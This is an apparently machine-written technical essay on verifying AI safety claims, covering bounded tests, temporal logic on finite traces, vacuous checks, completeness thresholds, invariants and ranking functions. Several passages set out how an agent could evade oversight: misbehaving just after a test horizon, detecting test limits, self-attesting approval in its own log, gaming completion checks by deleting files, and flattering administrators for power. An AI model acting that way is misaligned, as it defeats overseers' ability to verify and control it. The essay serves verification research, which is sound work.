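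Real computers have limited memory, so one could try to derive the time limit from it. A program with m bits of state, counting everything it can store and its current place in the code, has at most 2ᵐ configurations. If it receives no further input, then after 2ᵐ steps it must have stopped or, like a model with a fixed window, entered a cycle. So if it hasn't issued itself a credential within 2ᵐ steps, it never will, and the bounded claim with T = 2ᵐ is equivalent to the unlimited one.

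With 10 bits, this takes 1,024 steps. With 100 bits, it takes about 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. A full context window of a million tokens holds about 17.6 million bits, so it takes 10^5,301,030 steps, the same as the number of possible prompts.

Even a clever checker can't always do better here, according to another of Pérez-Acle's corollaries. Setting T = 2ᵐ in the budget theorem shows that any always-correct checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some program whose length in bits is proportional to m. The checker also needs nearly m bits of memory. If it needed much less, a program with m bits of state would have room to run the checker on itself and do the opposite of the checker's verdict. A small, trusted computer therefore can't reliably judge every program that runs on a much bigger one, unless it is allowed to abstain or gets help, such as a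 proof.

### How often do short tests fail on random programs?

These are worst-case results. Pérez-Acle used random programs to see how often short tests fail in more ordinary cases. The programs ran on a simple machine with three registers, each holding a whole number of any size. Their instructions could load, copy, increase, decrease and compare numbers, jump to another line, publish a value, return an answer, or perform the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle used 200,000 programs of each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in total.

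Measuring how often a test is wrong requires knowing the right answers, and a program's long run without misbehaving doesn't establish the right answer for that program. Pérez-Acle therefore labelled a program only on conclusive grounds, such as that it stopped, repeated a configuration, or had no forbidden instruction in its text. Pérez-Acle left programs that none of the methods could settle out of the results.

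Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. For each test length, the table shows the share of unsafe 24-instruction programs that wrongly passed.

| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 128 or more | None |

The 0.2% is probably fewer than ten programs. A 64-step test missed only two, and the latest first violation in the experiment came at step 123.

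For any given test, the error grew with program length. The eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions but nearly a third of those with 24. No test length works for every program. Pérez-Acle gives a program that counts down from a number k and performs the forbidden operation at step 2k + 3. With k = 499,999, it passes a test of a million steps and performs the forbidden operation on the next step.

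The Goldbach agent, which passed at every horizon up to a million steps, is a more extreme case. It checks about one even number per step, and mathematicians have already searched far enough to show that it can't misbehave before about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps.

A time limit can also cause a test to reject a compliant program. In the same experiment, Pérez-Acle tested the confidentiality requirement by running each program with both values of the secret bit and comparing what the two runs had published when time ran out. At every time limit from 64 steps upward, this test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. The 5,434 programs wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps all published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. A longer test doesn't help with these programs, because one run is still ahead of the other whenever the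 test stops.

The table doesn't show that 128 steps, or a number scaled up for a larger system, is enough for a trained AI system. A random list of instructions misbehaves by accident, usually within the first few steps, and rarely contains anything like a counter that waits for 1,000 "open" tokens. A trained system is far larger than 24 instructions and can respond to complicated conditions, including signs that somebody is testing it. The programs in the safety test also ran on one fixed input, so the results don't cover misbehaviour that only rare inputs trigger.

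Testing also creates a selection effect, because developers normally fix or discard a system that misbehaves. If they tested for 32 steps and discarded every program that failed, any unsafe programs left would misbehave only after step 32. A low rate of late violations among random programs is therefore weak evidence about a system that has already been through this process.

None of this shows that trained systems are more likely than random programs to misbehave late, and training could make them much safer. Pérez-Acle says that the simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave, and that choosing the programs differently would have given different rates.

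### Is this policy optimal for goal G?

A goal claim may also say that a system pursues some goal G as well as anything could. Suppose the system receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step that reflects how well G is being achieved. A policy is a rule that chooses an action after every possible history of actions and observations. The value of a policy after a given history is the expected total reward from then on, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value after any history.

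Suppose first that we know the environment, that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that all rewards and probabilities are exact fractions. If only the first m steps count, there are finitely many ways to act, and a computer can work out the value of each, so the claim "this policy is optimal" is decidable.

If rewards go on forever but count for less and less, a policy's value is an infinite sum. We can approximate this sum as closely as we like if a computer can carry out the policy. If some alternative is better, a close enough approximation will show it, but if the two policies have exactly equal value, no approximation can establish that. The claim that a policy is optimal therefore goes from decidable to Π₁.

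Finding a nearly optimal policy is easier than finding an optimal one. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that in a known environment that never ends, a computer can find a policy whose value is always within ε of the best, for any ε above zero. Their proof cuts off the sum of rewards once the remaining ones can no longer matter much. If a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay, everything beyond step 528 carries less than half a percent of the total weight, so a planner can ignore it when ε is 0.01. The amount of computation is again the problem, because with two actions and two possible observations at each step, a full search 528 steps ahead has about 10³¹⁸ branches.

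Leike and Hutter mainly study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives some prior probability to being in each environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, updates on what it observes, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

The levels in the table are upper bounds on how hard it is to tell which action such agents take. Δₙ is the class of questions that are both Σₙ and Πₙ. The Δ₂ questions are those a halting oracle could decide.

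| Agent | Finite lifetime | Infinite, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Known environment, within ε of optimal | Decidable | Decidable |
| Known environment, exactly optimal | Δ₂ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, within ε of optimal | Δ₂ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, exactly optimal | Δ₃ | Δ₄ |

In each case, settling for "within ε of optimal" lowers the level by one, because the agent no longer has to detect exact ties. For AIXI, an infinite horizon raises the level by one.

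That rise comes from a detail in the original definition of AIXI, which counts rewards only in futures that continue forever, although some of the environments AIXI considers may end. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action earns a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while another earns a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with nothing more to gain. AIXI as originally defined chooses the action with the tiny reward.

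Under this definition, looking further ahead can raise or lower an estimate of the total reward, because rewards disappear from the total when the future containing them ends. Leike and Hutter propose counting every reward the agent receives, so that estimates only rise as the planner looks further ahead. The infinite horizon then no longer adds a level.

A finite lifetime doesn't make AIXI computable under either definition. The proof is similar to that of the budget theorem, with the environment in the role of the program d. If a computer could run AIXI, an environment could run a copy of it, give no reward while the agent does what the copy does, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. AIXI would learn to predict this environment and expect almost no reward from its usual behaviour. But it gives this environment some fixed prior probability, so it would expect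 at least a certain amount of reward from deviating. It would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the copy predicts its actions. Limiting the agent's lifetime doesn't block this argument, because it doesn't limit the programs that AIXI has to consider as possible environments.

### A small world that the agent cannot fully see

Limiting the horizon can also make an undecidable problem decidable in a world with finitely many states and known rules, if the agent can't see which state the world is in.

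When the agent can see the state, an infinite horizon does not make planning much harder. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* explains that one can find a policy's long-run average reward by solving a set of linear equations, and can construct policies in polynomial time. Leike and Hutter also note that planning in such worlds is P-complete for both finite and infinite horizons.

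When the agent has only partial information, finding an optimal policy for a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, a result that *POMDP solution* credits to Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis. For infinite horizons, *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no procedure can always decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. It proves similar results for policies that aim for a high total reward, with or without discounting, for a high average reward, or to avoid certain states.

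The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which have finitely many states and move between them at random as they read a word. Earlier work had shown that no procedure can decide, for every such machine, whether it accepts some word with more than a given probability. An agent that sees nothing is in much the same position as someone choosing the word, because its plan is just a list of actions. Although the machine has finitely many states, the probabilities of being in each state can take infinitely many values, so they can act as an unlimited memory.

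Every plan in this problem is finite, but, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out, we can't say in advance how long a successful plan might have to be. If plans were limited to k actions, there would be finitely many to try, and a computer could calculate the exact probability that each one succeeds. Without a limit, the existence of a successful plan is only confirmable, meaning that a search can find one if it exists but can't always establish that none does.

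With discounted rewards, we can compute the best possible value to any desired accuracy by ignoring rewards far enough in the future, so only the exact comparison with the threshold is undecidable. Madani and colleagues show that without discounting, even an approximate answer can be impossible to compute.

Their result extends to checking whether a given policy is optimal. Given a planning problem with threshold c, we add an option at the start that succeeds with probability exactly c and ends the task either way. Choosing this option is optimal if and only if no plan in the original problem succeeds with probability above c. So no procedure can decide, for every problem of this kind, whether a given policy is optimal, even when the policy consists of a single action.

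## Which limits leave the claim its meaning?

A limit that makes a claim checkable also changes what the claim rules out. It weakens a "for all" claim, which then covers fewer cases, and strengthens a "there exists" claim, because the event must then happen within the limit.

### One quantifier at a time

Suppose each input contains one request, and let C(x, t) mean "on input x, the system has complied by step t". The claim that the system eventually complies on every input is ∀x ∃t C(x, t), which is Π₂.

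A deadline d(x) that a machine can compute from the input lowers the claim to Π₁, as it did for shutdown requests:

∀x ∃t ≤ d(x) C(x, t)

Any system that meets the deadline also complies eventually, so requiring a deadline preserves the guarantee of eventual compliance. The deadline is harder to satisfy, because a system that always complies one step late now fails.

If we limit x to n tokens and leave t unbounded, the claim is Σ₁. If it is true, a tester can confirm it by running the system on all these inputs in parallel until it has complied on every one. The time taken by the slowest run is then a deadline that the system meets on all of them. But nobody knows this deadline in advance, so if one run is still going after a year, the claim may still be true. The claim also doesn't cover inputs longer than n tokens.

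| Version | Level | Compared with the original | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Π₂ | – | How long compliance takes |
| Deadline on t | Π₁ | Stronger | Nothing the original covers |
| Inputs of at most n tokens | Σ₁ | Weaker | Longer inputs, and how long compliance takes |
| Both | Decidable | Neither stronger nor weaker | Longer inputs |

The never-claim contains only "for all" quantifiers, so every limit weakens it. "Eventually stops acquiring resources for good" contains both "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers. If we set a deadline for stopping, the claim gets stronger and drops from Π₃ to Π₁. If we instead limit how long the system must go without acquiring anything, say to one day, the claim drops only to Π₂ and gets weaker, since a system that acquires something every Monday would satisfy it.

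### Waiting for the limit to pass

A system that does nothing forbidden until step T + 1 satisfies "no violation within T steps". Pérez-Acle's countdown program does this for any T. He describes a similar program for inputs, which answers within three steps on every input except one number m, on which it runs forever. For any finite set of test inputs, some choice of m lies outside the set.

The limited claim is still informative because it rules out violations in the first T steps, but it is not evidence about step T + 1.

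### Runs that end

A cut-off does more damage to "eventually stops acquiring resources for good". For one input, the claim is

∃t ∀u (u > t → ¬Acq(x, u))

If we watch the system for H steps and limit both quantifiers to H, we can choose t = H. No step within that limit comes after step H, so there is nothing left to check, and the claim is true of every system, including one that acquires something at every step.

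We could write u ≥ t, so that the system must also be quiet at step t. The claim is then no longer true of every system, but it depends only on whether the system is quiet at step H. This is an instance of a general result in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi. Temporal logic is a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually". On an endless run, "always eventually p" means that p holds infinitely often, while "eventually always p" makes the different claim that p holds at every step from some point on. If the run ends, both mean that p holds at the last step.

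In a finite run, "always eventually p" requires p to hold at the last step, because no later step exists. If p holds there, every earlier step has a p still to come, so the claim is true. "Eventually always p" also holds exactly when p holds at the last step, because any stretch that reaches the end of the run includes that step, and that step alone is such a stretch.

If the toy agent receives a million "open" tokens and then one "close", it issues itself 999,001 credentials and does ordinary work at the final step. If we end the run there, "eventually always ordinary work" is true. A different agent that did ordinary work for a million steps and then issued itself one credential at the end would make the claim false.

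We can restore some meaning by fixing a step d, well before H, and claiming that the system acquires nothing between d and H. This claim covers a definite period and can be false. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) instead avoids the collapse by returning to endless runs and describing them through their finite beginnings. "Eventually always quiet" then becomes "there is a point after which every longer record passes a finite check". This keeps the original meaning but brings back both unbounded quantifiers, so the claim is Σ₂ again.

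### Requests that arrive just before the end

De Giacomo and Vardi note that "whenever a request arrives, a reply follows" keeps an interesting meaning on finite runs. But it is unclear how to treat a request that arrives just before the end. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (2023) distinguishes a strong reading, which counts an unanswered request as a failure, from a weak one, which treats it as still open. The paper prefers the weak reading because a run that could still turn out well should not count as bad. For a claim about an AI system, however, the weak reading of "eventually shuts down" is useless because every finite record satisfies it. Under the strong reading, a system can fail just because the record ended too soon.

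If the system has a deadline of 100 steps to respond to each request and we watch for 10,000 steps, we can judge every request made up to step 9,900. We leave out later requests because their deadlines fall after we stop watching.

A cut-off can also make a reasonable requirement impossible to meet. For example, a requirement might be that at least one audit takes place, that work follows every audit, that an audit follows every piece of work, and that the two never happen at once. An endless run can meet it by alternating between them, but every finite run stops with one of the two still required. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali use a formula of this shape in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* to show how much finite and infinite runs can differ.

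They also give a test for whether a requirement survives a cut-off. A requirement passes if its truth value stays the same when the finite run is extended forever with an "end" marker and nothing else happens. By their count, 17 of 18 common patterns for describing business processes pass, including "every a has a b after it" and "b happens only if a has happened before". "Always a", which isn't one of the 18, fails because a can hold throughout the finite run but doesn't hold in the extension.

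The pattern that fails forbids doing b immediately after a. The usual formula for it requires a next step after every a, so on a finite run a can't come last, which nobody intended. (The formula they print for "every b needs a new a since the previous b" also requires a next step, after every b, so it seems to have the same fault.)

### Claims that pass for the wrong reason

Engineers who use model checkers, programs that examine every reachable state of a system, call a claim vacuous when it holds too easily. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which is vacuously true of a system that never generates a request. They cite a 1997 observation from IBM's Haifa research laboratory that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware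 design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

The standard test for vacuity is to replace part of the claim and see whether the verdict changes. In the example, replacing "an acknowledgment eventually follows" with "false" turns the claim into "no request ever arrives". If the system still passes, the acknowledgment made no difference to the verdict. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe this idea as looking for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened.

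We can apply this test to "eventually stops acquiring resources for good", cut at step H. If we replace "acquires nothing at step u" with "false" and choose t = H as before, the claim is still true, so it is vacuous. But "no violation within T steps" passes the test, even for a system that misbehaves at step T + 1. "Eventually always quiet", in the form that depends on the last step, also passes, because changing what "quiet" means can change whether the claim is true. A vacuity check therefore detects claims with no content, but not those with less content than their wording suggests.

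A limit on input length can itself make a claim vacuous. Suppose we add an alarm to the toy agent and claim that whenever the counter reaches 1,000, the alarm sounds within ten steps. If inputs are limited to 999 tokens, the counter never reaches 1,000, so the claim holds even if the alarm is broken. Raising the limit to 1,000 tokens would expose the fault.

Putting explicit time limits into a claim doesn't prevent vacuity either. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) considers a requirement that, at some moment in the first 10 time units, either the speed is above 100 or it goes above 80 within the next 10. Any speed above 100 is also above 80, so the mention of 100 is redundant and the requirement just means that the speed goes above 80 within 20 time units.

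Some vacuous passes are harmless. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some reports of vacuity meaningless. For example, "if anyone offers the agent a credential, it declines" is vacuously true if the interface makes such offers impossible, and the developer may have built the interface to prevent them.

Checks on AI agents can also be vacuous. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined their own catalogue of checks that decide when an agent has finished a task. They found 47 that an agent could pass if the thing being checked was missing, so it could "finish" by deleting a file. All 47 had already shipped and passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known references, so it never examined an invented case in a law reporter that wasn't on the list.

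### Limits that come from the use of the system

A deadline should depend on what the overseer needs. Suppose a payment becomes irreversible after 60 minutes, a monitor can take up to 20 minutes to flag it, and a person can take another 30 to decide whether to cancel it. The system must then cancel the payment within 10 minutes of being told to. A claim with a one-hour deadline would be no harder to check but useless to this overseer. If the claim counts steps instead of minutes, someone also has to know how long a step can take.

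The natural limit for a claim that a system will never do something is the length of its deployment. If the operator switches the system off for good at step T, misbehavior that would have begun at step T + 1 doesn't happen. This works only if nothing the system started, such as a scheduled job or a copy of itself, keeps acting afterwards. Restarting the system instead of retiring it raises further questions, which depend on what it remembers. An operator who extends the deployment needs a new claim with a larger T.

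Updates can leave a gap in the covered period. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if a modified system starts work before the verifier has finished checking it, nobody has yet certified the version in use. Halting the system until the check is complete closes the gap but causes some delay.

### Limits that something enforces

If the interface rejects every input of more than n tokens, then "all inputs of at most n tokens" covers everything the system can receive, so the limit doesn't weaken the claim. If n is only the longest prompt that the developers expected, the system can still receive longer prompts, which the claim doesn't cover. The limit also has to apply to the right quantity. For instance, a limit on the length of each message doesn't limit the length of the whole conversation.

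Pérez-Acle gives Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, as an example of a system that enforces a limit on running time. Every transaction has a computation limit, known as gas, so a claim about what a transaction does within that limit covers everything it can do.

It is easy to write down a limit and forget to enforce it. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied their measuring method to their own paper and found six cases where they had declared a bound in a readable place but nothing enforced it. One was in the hypothesis of one of their propositions.

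They also show how limits on the parts of a system can fail to limit the whole. In their design, each task has a maximum number of attempts, but a task that fails may send work back to an earlier task, which restores the spent attempts. If every task has its own allowance of such repairs, two tasks can go on repairing each other forever, with both counters showing credit. A single allowance of R repairs for the whole system prevents this. The total number of attempts is then at most

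(R + 1) × (the sum of the tasks' individual limits)

so three tasks with four attempts each and two repairs overall can use at most 36 attempts.

A limit that the software checks only between attempts would not stop an attempt that never ends, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also enforce the spending limit during each attempt. They hold back part of the budget so that an agent that hits the limit can still write a handover.

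### Who picks the limit, and when?

The order of the quantifiers matters here too, because no single length of test exposes every program that misbehaves. If a tester announces the test length T first, the programmer can then write a program that misbehaves only after T.

Choosing T after studying the system can be worse if the tester is free to pick any value at which the system passes. Nearly any system satisfies "no violation within T steps" for some T, since it only has to behave at the first step. A developer who finds that the toy agent misbehaves at 1,000 tokens could set the limit at 999 and publish a true claim. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same point about safety criteria, arguing that if a criterion were redefined to match whatever the system did, every system would pass and certification would be meaningless.

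It is better to derive the limit from the deployment and set it before seeing any results. Even then, repeated testing and repair can fit a system to the test. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a test set to guide repairs to their checks, and the repaired checks correctly rejected all 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work in that set. When the researchers froze the checks and damaged the work in new ways, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of it.

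### Can the system tell where the limit is?

A system that plans to misbehave at step T + 1 has to detect when it reaches that step. Counting to a million takes only 20 bits of memory, so almost any agent can do it, and an agent that can read the date may not need to count.

A system's ability to detect that it is near a limit doesn't matter if the check covers every case within the limits and the deployment stays within them, because the check then includes whatever the system does when it detects this. Detection becomes a problem when testers try only a sample of inputs, or use good behaviour inside the limits as evidence about behaviour outside them.

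A tester can keep the limit secret by choosing it at random, but a system can still improve its odds of avoiding detection by waiting longer to misbehave. Suppose that after each step the test continues with probability 0.99, so it reaches step D with probability 0.99^(D − 1). The test then has about a 37% chance of catching a system that waits until step 100 to misbehave, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance if the system waits until step 1,000.

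### Discounting as a soft horizon

The same powers of 0.99 appear when we discount future rewards. Let the reward at each step be between 0 and 1, and let a reward at step k count for γ^(k − 1), where the discount factor γ is 0.99. The most that all rewards after step n can add up to is

γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + ... = γⁿ / (1 − γ) = 100 × 0.99ⁿ

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, the discounted total is at most 100, and everything after the first n steps adds at most 100 × 0.99ⁿ. That bound first falls to 0.01 or below at n = 917. With γ = 0.999, the corresponding bound is 1,000 × 0.999ⁿ, which first falls to 0.01 or below at n = 11,508.

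This is useful for computing values, but it is a poor horizon for a never-claim. Suppose we count credentials in the same discounted way and claim that the total never exceeds 0.01. A system can satisfy this claim by behaving perfectly for 917 steps and then issuing itself a credential at every later step. Discounting removes the abrupt cutoff at step T but still gives late violations almost no weight.

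Discounting gives "eventually" claims a soft deadline. Suppose a system scores 0.99^t if it complies t steps after a request, and 0 if it never complies. If we require a score of at least 0.5, a deterministic system must comply within 68 steps. A random system can meet the requirement on average without being reliable. For example, a system that complies immediately with probability 0.6 and otherwise never complies has an average score of 0.6, so it passes even though it ignores 40% of requests. If the concern is ignored requests, a hard deadline with a stated probability of failure is clearer.

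Discounting its own rewards in this way would not necessarily stop a system from accumulating power over the long term. The system would give little weight to rewards more than 917 steps away, but those steps are counted from the present, so at step 500 its horizon would extend to step 1,417. It could keep acquiring resources indefinitely, as long as each acquisition brought rewards soon enough.

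### Approval before acting

We can sometimes follow Pérez-Acle's advice and reword a claim so that a finite record confirms it, instead of limiting the claim. One of his examples is "publishes a signed attestation before acting". Once the attestation is in the log with no action before it, no later event can make the claim false.

The wording needs care, though. "Acts only if it has obtained approval" corresponds to one of the patterns that De Giacomo and colleagues list, and it is true of a system that never asks for approval and never acts. A log with neither approvals nor actions doesn't confirm it, because the next line might record an unapproved action. This version is Π₁ even for a single input. To make it confirmable, we have to require that the approval actually comes:

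∃t (approval at step t, and no action before t)

"Eventually obtains approval" is Σ₁ for one input. For every input, it becomes ∀x ∃t, which is Π₂, while "acts only if it has obtained approval" stays at Π₁. Replacing the second wording with the first therefore makes the universal claim harder to settle. It also requires the system to obtain approval even when it has nothing to do. A deadline for obtaining approval would bring the universal claim back to Π₁.

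The reworded requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because one approval at the start covers every action that follows. If each action needs a new approval, the claim begins with "always" again and no finite record can confirm it. A gate can still enforce the rule by blocking each unapproved action.

The record of the approval must also be trustworthy. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check "self-attestation" when it applies a strict rule to a value supplied by the party being judged. An agent could pass such a check by writing "approved" in its own log. They propose consulting something the agent can't control, which here could be a record that the approver keeps.

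Even with honest records, the reworded claim rules out less than "never seeks power" does. It allows the system as much power as someone will approve, and a system that is good at flattering administrators may win approval for a lot of power.

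## When does a finite check prove the claim for all lengths and times?

A developer can sometimes derive a limit from the system itself, so that checking up to that limit proves the claim for all lengths and times. Other proofs need no limit. Both kinds use the system's state, which is everything about the system that can affect what it does next. The toy agent's state is the value of its counter, because the agent never reads its log.

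### Checking far enough

Suppose a system has N states, some of which count as violations. The shortest run from the start to a violation can't visit the same state twice, because cutting out everything between the two visits would give a shorter run. It therefore visits at most N states, which takes at most N − 1 steps. If the system can't reach a violation within N − 1 steps, it can never reach one.

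A length with this property is called a completeness threshold. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues explain in *Completeness and complexity of bounded model checking* that one exists for every finite system and every requirement in linear temporal logic, a language for stating requirements about single runs.

If the toy agent has a ten-bit counter that stops at 1,023, it has 1,024 states, so a check of 1,023 steps is long enough. This check finds the violation at step 1,000. With two possible tokens, there are about 10³⁰⁸ inputs of 1,023 tokens, but we don't have to try them all. We can list the states that the agent can reach in one step, then in two, and so on, without exploring any state twice. This takes at most 2,048 calculations.

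A threshold smaller than N − 1 is often enough. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) gives the standard ones. For "never" claims, the threshold is the diameter, the greatest number of steps between any two states by the shortest route. For "eventually" claims, it is the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that repeats no state. A run that avoids the event for longer than that must repeat a state, so the system could go round the same loop forever without the event happening.

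The two numbers can be very different. If each of the N states leads to every other in one step, the diameter is 1 and the recurrence diameter is N − 1. According to *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021), computing the recurrence diameter is NP-hard even given a complete list of states and steps, and NEXP-hard given a short description of the system.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks for violations within k steps by turning the question into a logical formula:

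Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ ... ∨ Bad(sₖ))

A program called a SAT solver then searches for states s₀ to sₖ that make the formula true. If it finds some, they form a run that ends in a violation. If none exist, the tester increases k and tries again. For an "eventually" claim, the formula instead describes a run that avoids the event and returns to an earlier state.

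Biere, Heljanko and colleagues (2006) note in *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* that engineers have mainly used bounded model checking to find bugs. It produces short counterexamples quickly, but to prove a claim, the check must reach the threshold.

For a language model with a million-token window, N is about 10^5,301,030, so N − 1 is too large to be a useful threshold. The diameter can be far smaller. If the user can fill the whole window, every possible window is at most a million tokens away, so a violation can't take much longer than that to reach. But there are still just as many windows to check, so a small threshold doesn't always make the check feasible.

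Thresholds are more useful for abstractions, which are simplified systems that merge many states into one. An abstraction must allow every step that any of the merged states could take, so if it can't reach a violation, neither can the original. A violation that the abstraction can reach may still be impossible in the original. For the repaired toy agent, whose counter sticks at 999, we can merge all 1,000 counter values into one state, and every token leads from that state back to itself.

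An abstraction can cover infinitely many systems. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports on algorithms that let a group of computers cooperate even when some are faulty. For the synchronous algorithms, in which all computers proceed in rounds, the diameters were between 1 and 8. The solver treats the number of computers as an unknown, so a check of at most eight steps covers groups of every size.

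### Testing from the outside

Someone who can't see the state can still use a completeness threshold if they have a trustworthy limit on the number of states. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) uses the fact that two finite automata, each with at most c states, agree on every input if they give the same yes-or-no answers on all inputs of length up to 2c − 2.

To see why, we can put the two automata side by side, which gives at most 2c states, and sort the states into two groups by their answer. In each round, we split any group whose members give different answers on some input one token longer than those already considered. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will. Each earlier round adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states, so the splitting ends after at most 2c − 2 rounds. If the two starting states are still in the same group,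 the automata give the same answer on every input.

For a never-claim, the second automaton can be a single state that always outputs "no violation", so the same argument gives a limit of c − 1 tokens.

This kind of test takes much longer than a search through known states. An agent might issue itself a credential after one particular code of 1,000 tokens, each "open" or "close". Such an agent needs only 1,001 states, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible codes. A long test input can contain several codes, but at most one new code ends at each token, so ruling them all out takes at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tokens.

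The tests also can't establish the limit on states. A tester who assumes that the toy agent has at most 500 states will try every input of up to 499 tokens and wrongly conclude that it is safe. The limit has to come from other knowledge about the system, such as the size of its memory.

### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a condition on the state that meets three requirements:

1. It holds at the start.
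2. If it holds before a step, it holds after the step, whatever the input.
3. It rules out the forbidden event.

For the repaired toy agent, we can use the condition "the counter is at most 999". It holds at the start, when the counter is 0. Every step preserves it, because an "open" token can't move the counter past 999, "close" sets it to 0, and a blank leaves it unchanged. The agent issues itself a credential only at 1,000 or more, so the condition rules that out. These few checks prove ∀x ∀t ¬Bad(x, t), and they would be just as short if the counter stuck at a billion and the credential threshold were above that. If an operator can restart the agent, the restart has to preserve the condition too.

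Every safe system has an inductive invariant: the system is in a state it can reach from the start. This invariant helps only if we can describe those states and check the three requirements. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) note in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that finding a useful invariant is undecidable in general. ZFC can't prove the safety of q, the program that searches for a proof of its own safety, so there is no suitable condition that ZFC can prove meets all three requirements for q.

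### When the claim is true but not inductive

In a variant of the toy agent, "open" adds 2 to the counter, with no upper limit, and the agent issues itself a credential only when the counter is exactly 999. This agent is safe because its counter is always even. But the condition "the counter is not 999" fails the second requirement, because it holds at 997 and an "open" token would then make it false. The condition doesn't exclude 997, even though the agent can never reach it.

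One solution is to prove something stronger. "The counter is even" holds at 0, survives every token and rules out 999.

The other is k-induction, which assumes that the last k states were all good instead of only the last one. Writing P for "no violation", we check that the first k states of every run satisfy P, and that

P(s₀) ∧ ... ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) → P(sₖ)

holds for all sequences of states, including ones that the system can't reach.

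For the new agent, this fails for every k, because the agent could stay at 997 reading blanks for k steps before an "open" arrives. We can exclude such sequences by requiring all states to be different, since a shortest run to a violation never repeats a state. The longest remaining sequence that leads to 999 is 1, 3, 5, ..., 997, which contains 499 states. No other state leads to 1, so k-induction succeeds at k = 500. If the forbidden value were 3, it would succeed at k = 2.

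With k-induction, a computer can try larger and larger values of k, so nobody has to notice that the counter is even. But the formula is longer, because here it has to describe 500 steps instead of the one step needed with the stronger invariant.

### Ranking functions for "eventually"

Henzinger and colleagues point out that invariants suit safety properties, but liveness properties need more demanding methods such as ranking functions. A ranking function gives each state a non-negative whole number that falls at every step until the required event happens. Since the number can't fall forever, the event must happen.

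Suppose that after a shutdown request an agent accepts no new jobs, finishes one job per step, and switches off when none are left. The number of remaining jobs is a ranking function. It also limits how long the jobs can take, because an agent with 40 jobs left will finish them within 40 steps.

Some systems always stop, but we can't bound in advance how long they will take. Suppose an agent has large and small jobs, and finishing a large job can create any finite number of small ones, while finishing a small job creates nothing. We can rank states by the pair (large jobs, small jobs), comparing the first number before the second. The first number can fall only finitely often, and between those falls the second can also fall only finitely often, so the agent always finishes.

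A similar argument works for the claim "eventually stops acquiring resources for good". If each acquisition uses one unit of a budget that never increases, an agent that starts with 50 units can make at most 50 acquisitions on any input. The claim is Π₃ in general, but for this agent we only need to check that no step increases the budget and that every acquisition reduces it.

### Supermartingales for randomised systems

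For a randomised system, we can often find a function that falls on average, even though there may be none that falls at every step. Such a function is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. If it can't go below zero and its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount ε per step until shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1, and the expected number of steps is at most the starting value divided by ε.

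Suppose that at each step the agent's backlog falls by one job with probability 3/4 and grows by one with probability 1/4. The expected change is −1/2, so an agent with ten jobs shuts down after at most 20 steps on average. The symmetric random walk has an infinite average return time, so it can't have a certificate of this kind and needs a subtler one.

Supermartingales can also limit the probability of a violation. Suppose the agent issues itself a credential if its backlog ever reaches 20. Let V = 3^(backlog − 20), which is 1 when the backlog is 20. Its expected value after one step is

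¼ × 3V + ¾ × V/3 = V

so it stays the same on average. Starting from ten jobs, V is 3⁻¹⁰, or 1/59,049. If the agent reached a backlog of 20 with a higher probability than that, the average of V would have to rise, because V equals 1 there and is never negative. The probability of a credential is therefore at most 1 in 59,049, however long the agent runs.

V can be another neural network, trained to meet the conditions on sampled states, as long as a verifier then checks them on all states. If V is badly trained, the developer may be left without a proof, but a sound verifier won't accept a V that violates the conditions.

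### What has been proved about learned controllers

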